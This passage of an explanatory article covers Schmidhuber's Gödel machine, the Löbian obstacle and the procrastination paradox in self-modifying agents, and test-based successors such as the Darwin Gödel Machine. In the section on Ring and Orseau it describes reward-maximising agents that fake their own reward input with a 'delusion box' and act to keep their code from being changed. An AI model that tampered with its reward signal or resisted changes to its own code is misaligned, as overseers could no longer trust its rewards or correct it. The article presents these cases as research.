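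Schmidhuber illustrates the Gödel machine with a robot that needs at least one litre of petrol an hour and must find hidden depots with limited supplies. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends after at most 100 years, or earlier if it runs out of petrol or falls off a cliff. The robot does not know how the environment works, but one of its axioms is that the environment is sampled from the speed prior.

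Suppose the robot has found three depots, each ten kilometres after the last. A short, fast program that places a depot every ten kilometres explains this well. The speed prior gives very little weight to a program that fits the same facts but computes for a year before placing the next depot. The proof searcher can use these weights to bound the chance of reaching petrol by each route. Exact probabilities could take exponential time to calculate, but rough bounds may be enough to prove that one route is better.

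Searching for the proof uses petrol too, so a quick proof of a modest improvement may be worth more than a slow proof of a large one. Schmidhuber gives a similar example of an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to optimise its route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and decide the details on the way. For this case he uses a weaker target theorem that requires only that the rewrite not make things worse.

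The robot's proofs depend on the axiom that the speed prior describes its world well. If petrol deliveries depend on real chance, which the prior rules out, this axiom is false and the robot's calculations may be wrong.

### Useful rewrites without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with the usual axioms of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These may include some target theorems, and a Gödel machine does not make the corresponding rewrites, however useful they would be. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a related limit. No general procedure can determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

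Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many cases, whereas a machine with a limited life deals with only a limited number of events. He adds that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "then humans cannot do much either". The second reply is less convincing, because people often adopt a change without proof and keep it if the results improve.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group had built learners that modified themselves, and a procedure called the success-story algorithm periodically undid changes that had not led to faster reward. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because past success does not show that a change was the best available. A Gödel machine can also learn from experience, but it can act on evidence for a rewrite only if its axioms allow it to derive a proof about expected utility. Later self-improving systems dropped the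 proof requirement and relied on tests.

Another objection is that the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that gives huge rewards for no effort. Schmidhuber answers that the machine would first have to prove the replacement useful according to its present utility function. The same rule applies to changes to its axioms, such as adding theorems it has already proved so that later proofs are shorter. But if the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the machine will correct it only if it can prove the correction useful according to the mistaken function.

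### Are the proofs too hard to find?

In 2009, Schmidhuber conceded that theorem provers could not yet prove non-trivial theorems in reasonable time without human help at crucial points. But he argued that important proofs increasingly relied on computer search, and that when a proof is hard to find, people face the same limits as machines. He left open which theorems a designer should supply at the start so that the machine would not have to prove them.

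AI has since become much better at finding proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

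The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had accepted it. The objection that computers cannot find hard proofs is therefore much weaker in pure mathematics.

A target theorem is about a running program, and AI has also made progress in proving facts about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A target theorem covers much more than a security property, since it compares the total reward that two programs would earn over a lifetime.

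Proof checkers can also contain errors, and a Gödel machine that accepts one false proof may rewrite itself badly. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, after AI agents had helped to expose flaws in Lean's checker, Claude wrote a new one under close human supervision and proved it consistent. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-written Lean code, including confirming that the code proves the intended statement.

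Proving the Riemann hypothesis also requires no facts about the physical world. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. All three are principles of logic and mathematics, such as the principle that two statements are equal if each implies the other. A Gödel machine also needs axioms about its hardware, rewards and environment. A better theorem prover cannot make these true, so if the lever in Schmidhuber's example is broken, a faster prover will reach the wrong rewrite sooner.

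Schmidhuber recognises part of this problem. He suggests that, because all physical hardware makes errors, a realistic Gödel machine should treat theorems about itself as true only with a certain probability. Its designers would still have to choose axioms that give the right probabilities.

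## What alignment researchers found about self-rewriting agents (2011–2026)

If an agent's code is part of the world, hardware errors can change it, other things may read or overwrite it, and the agent may be able to tamper with its own sensors. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, began by asking what an agent like AIXI would do under these conditions.

### AIXI inside its own world

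Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its percepts with anything it chooses. Since the reward is part of the percept, an agent that maximises reward will set the box to report the maximum reward, 1, in every cycle. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to a world where the box exists and honest work earns 0.5 per cycle. Using the box earns at least p on average, and ignoring it earns at most 0.5p + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds two thirds, if not sooner.

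Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent this kind of self-delusion. Schmidhuber's safeguard against a bogus utility function does not help, because the delusion box leaves the function unchanged and feeds it false input. If the function counts reward bits as they arrive, faking them raises utility, and the machine may be able to prove that it does.

In a second set-up, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. An agent that already gets full reward from the box can only lose reward if its code changes. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the only alternative program always sets the reward to zero, and argue that the best reward-maximiser then acts exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to keep its code intact. Of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid the box, because faked percepts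 teach it nothing about the outside world.

These agents at least take changes to their code into account, unlike AIXI and its computable version, AIXI(t,l). For example, a robot running AIXI(t,l) and carrying goods worth $1 might meet a trader who will swap them for goods worth $100, but only after inspecting the robot's memory and finding a short program there that can only hand over the goods. AIXI(t,l) controls nothing in the robot's memory except its output, so it never gets the deal, however many rounds it plays and however large t and l are.

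A similar failure can occur even if no one reads the code. Suppose the robot can cheat its partner only after a long computation, and the partner refuses to cooperate with a robot that has heated up from computing. Each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if the partner refuses. AIXI(t,l) runs its whole list of programs in every cycle, so it is always hot and always gets 1. A programmer could fix the trading game by letting AIXI(t,l) choose a temporary program for the robot and restoring the original afterwards, but this requires the programmer, rather than the agent, to foresee the problem.

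The most direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to have it predict both its actions and its percepts with a single Solomonoff prior. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They show that, in an environment where each percept repeats the last action, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule for some sequences of actions, though joint AIXI might never choose those sequences. The prior's probabilities for the next digit add up to less than 1, because some programs print the history so far and then nothing more. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 is enough for joint AIXI to learn any deterministic, computable environment. Whether rescaling also works for random environments is an open question.

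One more elaborate repair uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that use the same devices, so that AIXI's list of possible worlds can include worlds that contain AIXI. Another, Self-AIXI, predicts its own policy as well as its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI with reflective oracles still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement.

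### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine has limited computing power and axioms about its own code, so it can at least pose the question. To approve a successor that will also act on proofs, it has to show that acting on those proofs will turn out well. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. It applies to any formal system T with the usual axioms of arithmetic:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S.

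The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the axiom "S is false" to T. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove S.
3. Adding "S is false" produces a contradiction only if T proves S. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. So T proves S.

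A system that could prove "whatever I prove is true" for every statement would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. People who use a consistent system may well believe its theorems are true, but the system cannot prove this about itself.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying AI and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles.

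Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the obstacle for an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest a different action together with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Now the suggestion is to rewrite the agent into a successor of the same design, and the agent tries to reason as follows:

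1. The successor will either take its own default action or take an action that it has proved at least as good.
2. If it has proved this, it is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default action.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as mine, so the rewrite is acceptable.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, and step 4 from facts about the environment. Step 2 is a problem if both agents use T, because T then has to prove that its own theorems of this kind are true. By Löb's theorem, T would already prove that every action is at least as good as the default, so the default would be the worst possible action.

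The agent's designers relied on step 2 when they judged the design safe. The agent can also check any particular proof that its successor might produce. But as a commenter in the forum discussion *AI reflection problem* observes, the agent would have to vouch for all of these proofs before the successor produces them.

### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent the missing axiom would make it inconsistent, and an example shows how such an agent could go wrong. Suppose the agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, it can either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

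The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It trusts that whatever the next version proves is true, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that whatever its next version proves is true. It therefore fails to prove that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its default action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle protects the agent here, and that any way around it must not bring the paradox back.

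### Seven rewrites, or infinitely many

One way around this problem is for each successor to use a weaker system. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 adds the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on up to T7. An agent that uses T7 can justify a successor that uses T6, which can justify one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and cannot justify an eighth by this argument. Starting with T1000 would only raise the limit to 1,000 rewrites.

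Fallenstein found a more promising sequence in 2013. It is infinite, all its theorems are true, and each system can prove that the next one's theorems are true, so the rewrites never have to stop. However, these proofs cover only theorems of the form "this condition holds at every time step", and a computer must be able to check the condition at each step. An example is "The AI has not destroyed the world by step n", for every n.

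Some reward goals also fit this form. If later rewards count for less and less, the reward still to come after any step has a known limit. The agent can then break the comparison of two infinite totals into finite calculations, one for each pair of cut-off points. The button goal doesn't fit because it requires a press at some unspecified step.

### Does a Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

Fallenstein and Soares see a problem on both sides of the Gödel machine's target theorem, which requires that switching to the new software beat continuing with the old. If the new software is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the old one cannot prove that the new one's later rewrites will be good. The old software would also keep accepting rewrites based on proofs. Because the machine cannot prove its axioms consistent, it cannot rule out that a contradiction in them will one day lead the old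 software to accept the best possible rewrite by luck. Fallenstein and Soares infer that the machine can never prove any action strictly better than continuing with its current software.

Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by arguing that the first proof already covers them, because the target theorem compares two options with all their consequences included. This is correct once the machine has found a proof, but it gives no reason to think that the machine will find one, and Löb's theorem makes it hard to include the consequences of future proofs.

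But Schmidhuber's lever example shows that "never" is too strong. In it, each step of waiting loses a reward that no later program can recover. Switching now would therefore be strictly better even if a contradiction led the old software to the perfect program one step later.

The lever example is a special case, though. A commenter in *AI reflection problem* notes that in such simple scenarios the machine jumps straight to its final strategy, so it never improves its proof checker. For harder problems, where the best strategy may be uncomputable or impossible to prove best, the commenter found no convincing argument that the search would ever succeed.

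A faster proof searcher is a more typical improvement, but it is harder to justify than it looks. Suppose the new searcher would find the same rewrites as the old one, only sooner. This helps if those rewrites are good, but the machine can assume that only if it can show that its future proofs will be sound.

Rewrites that don't change the search are easier to justify. Suppose a rewrite speeds up the problem solver, and the machine can show that the searcher would still accept the same rewrites at the same times, with the same effects. Those effects are then equal on both sides of the target theorem, so the extra reward in the meantime is enough to prove it. Wei Dai had proposed something similar, in which the old system proves that the new one has exactly the same theorems, without having to prove those theorems true. According to a reply in the same discussion, an agent could use this approach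 to justify copying its theorem prover, but not the rule by which it acts on the theorems.

So a Gödel machine can make some useful rewrites despite the obstacle. The obstacle most affects rewrites that would make the machine better at improving itself, which are the main reason for building one.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics doubt that limits on what an agent can prove about itself would prevent it from improving itself. People make plans that depend on their own future decisions without proving anything about themselves, and engineers routinely verify programs even though no method works for every program. A self-improving agent could likewise stick to rewrites that are simple enough to analyse.

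Defenders reply that engineers analyse a program they have in front of them. A self-improving agent has to approve a successor that will design further successors, whose code does not exist yet. The agent therefore needs a general argument that a careful successor will accept only safe rewrites, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

The reply is persuasive for agents that insist on proof, but its relevance depends largely on whether any such agents will exist. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but expect advanced systems to use it on source code when they need very high confidence. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch first tiling results for agents that maximise expected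 utility. But a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed in 2013 to avoid the obstacle turned out to suffer from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Tests instead of proofs

The systems that later took the Gödel machine's name dropped the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system help, so they test each change. Their system starts with an archive of one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed and the code can change. Each of 80 rounds goes like this:

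1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents attempt another 140.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The agents had learned, among other things, to view selected lines of a file and to make several attempts and choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same code with a newer language model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%, so the gains did not depend on one model. Progress soon tapered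 off in a comparison run where the original agent wrote all the changes.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, and the best agent has two such ancestors. A Gödel machine would accept a temporary loss only if it had proved that the loss would lead to a larger gain later.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives up any guarantee beyond its test results. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability. The tests also cover only programming. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments, kept a record of all changes and found no harmful behaviour. But they warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, misalignment could grow from one generation to the next, while the code becomes harder for people to understand.

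*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argued that tests are unsuitable for rewrites that could fail catastrophically, because the risk recurs with every rewrite. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 100 of them safely is about 37%. Proofs avoid this recurring risk as long as the axioms are true.

Statistical tests can limit the total chance of wrongly accepting a rewrite, however many rewrites an agent considers. A designer might allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first rewrite and halve the allowance for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a measured gain of five percentage points on about 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would justify the first rewrite, and each later one would need about 550 more tasks than the one before. The limit applies only to the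 average score on tasks of this kind, and a rare disaster may not affect that average at all.

A test score also measures what an agent can do now, whereas the target theorem covers everything its successors will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from Schmidhuber's group, is meant to address this difference. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it guides its search with a measure for whole clades (in biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a promising parent. The measure approximates the Gödel machine's criterion but provides no proof about descendants that do not exist yet.

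The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can even edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This brings them closer to Schmidhuber's design, but keeping part of the system fixed has advantages. A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling agents, suggests that assuming a fixed top level might make it easier to show that the AI below it will have desirable properties. Zhang and colleagues mention an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

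A commenter in *AI reflection problem* proposed a version with proofs, in which a fixed program never alters itself but looks for provably better programs to act in the world. The commenter admitted that this design shares AIXI's blind spot, because the program that acts in the world might accidentally destroy the hardware that the fixed program runs on.
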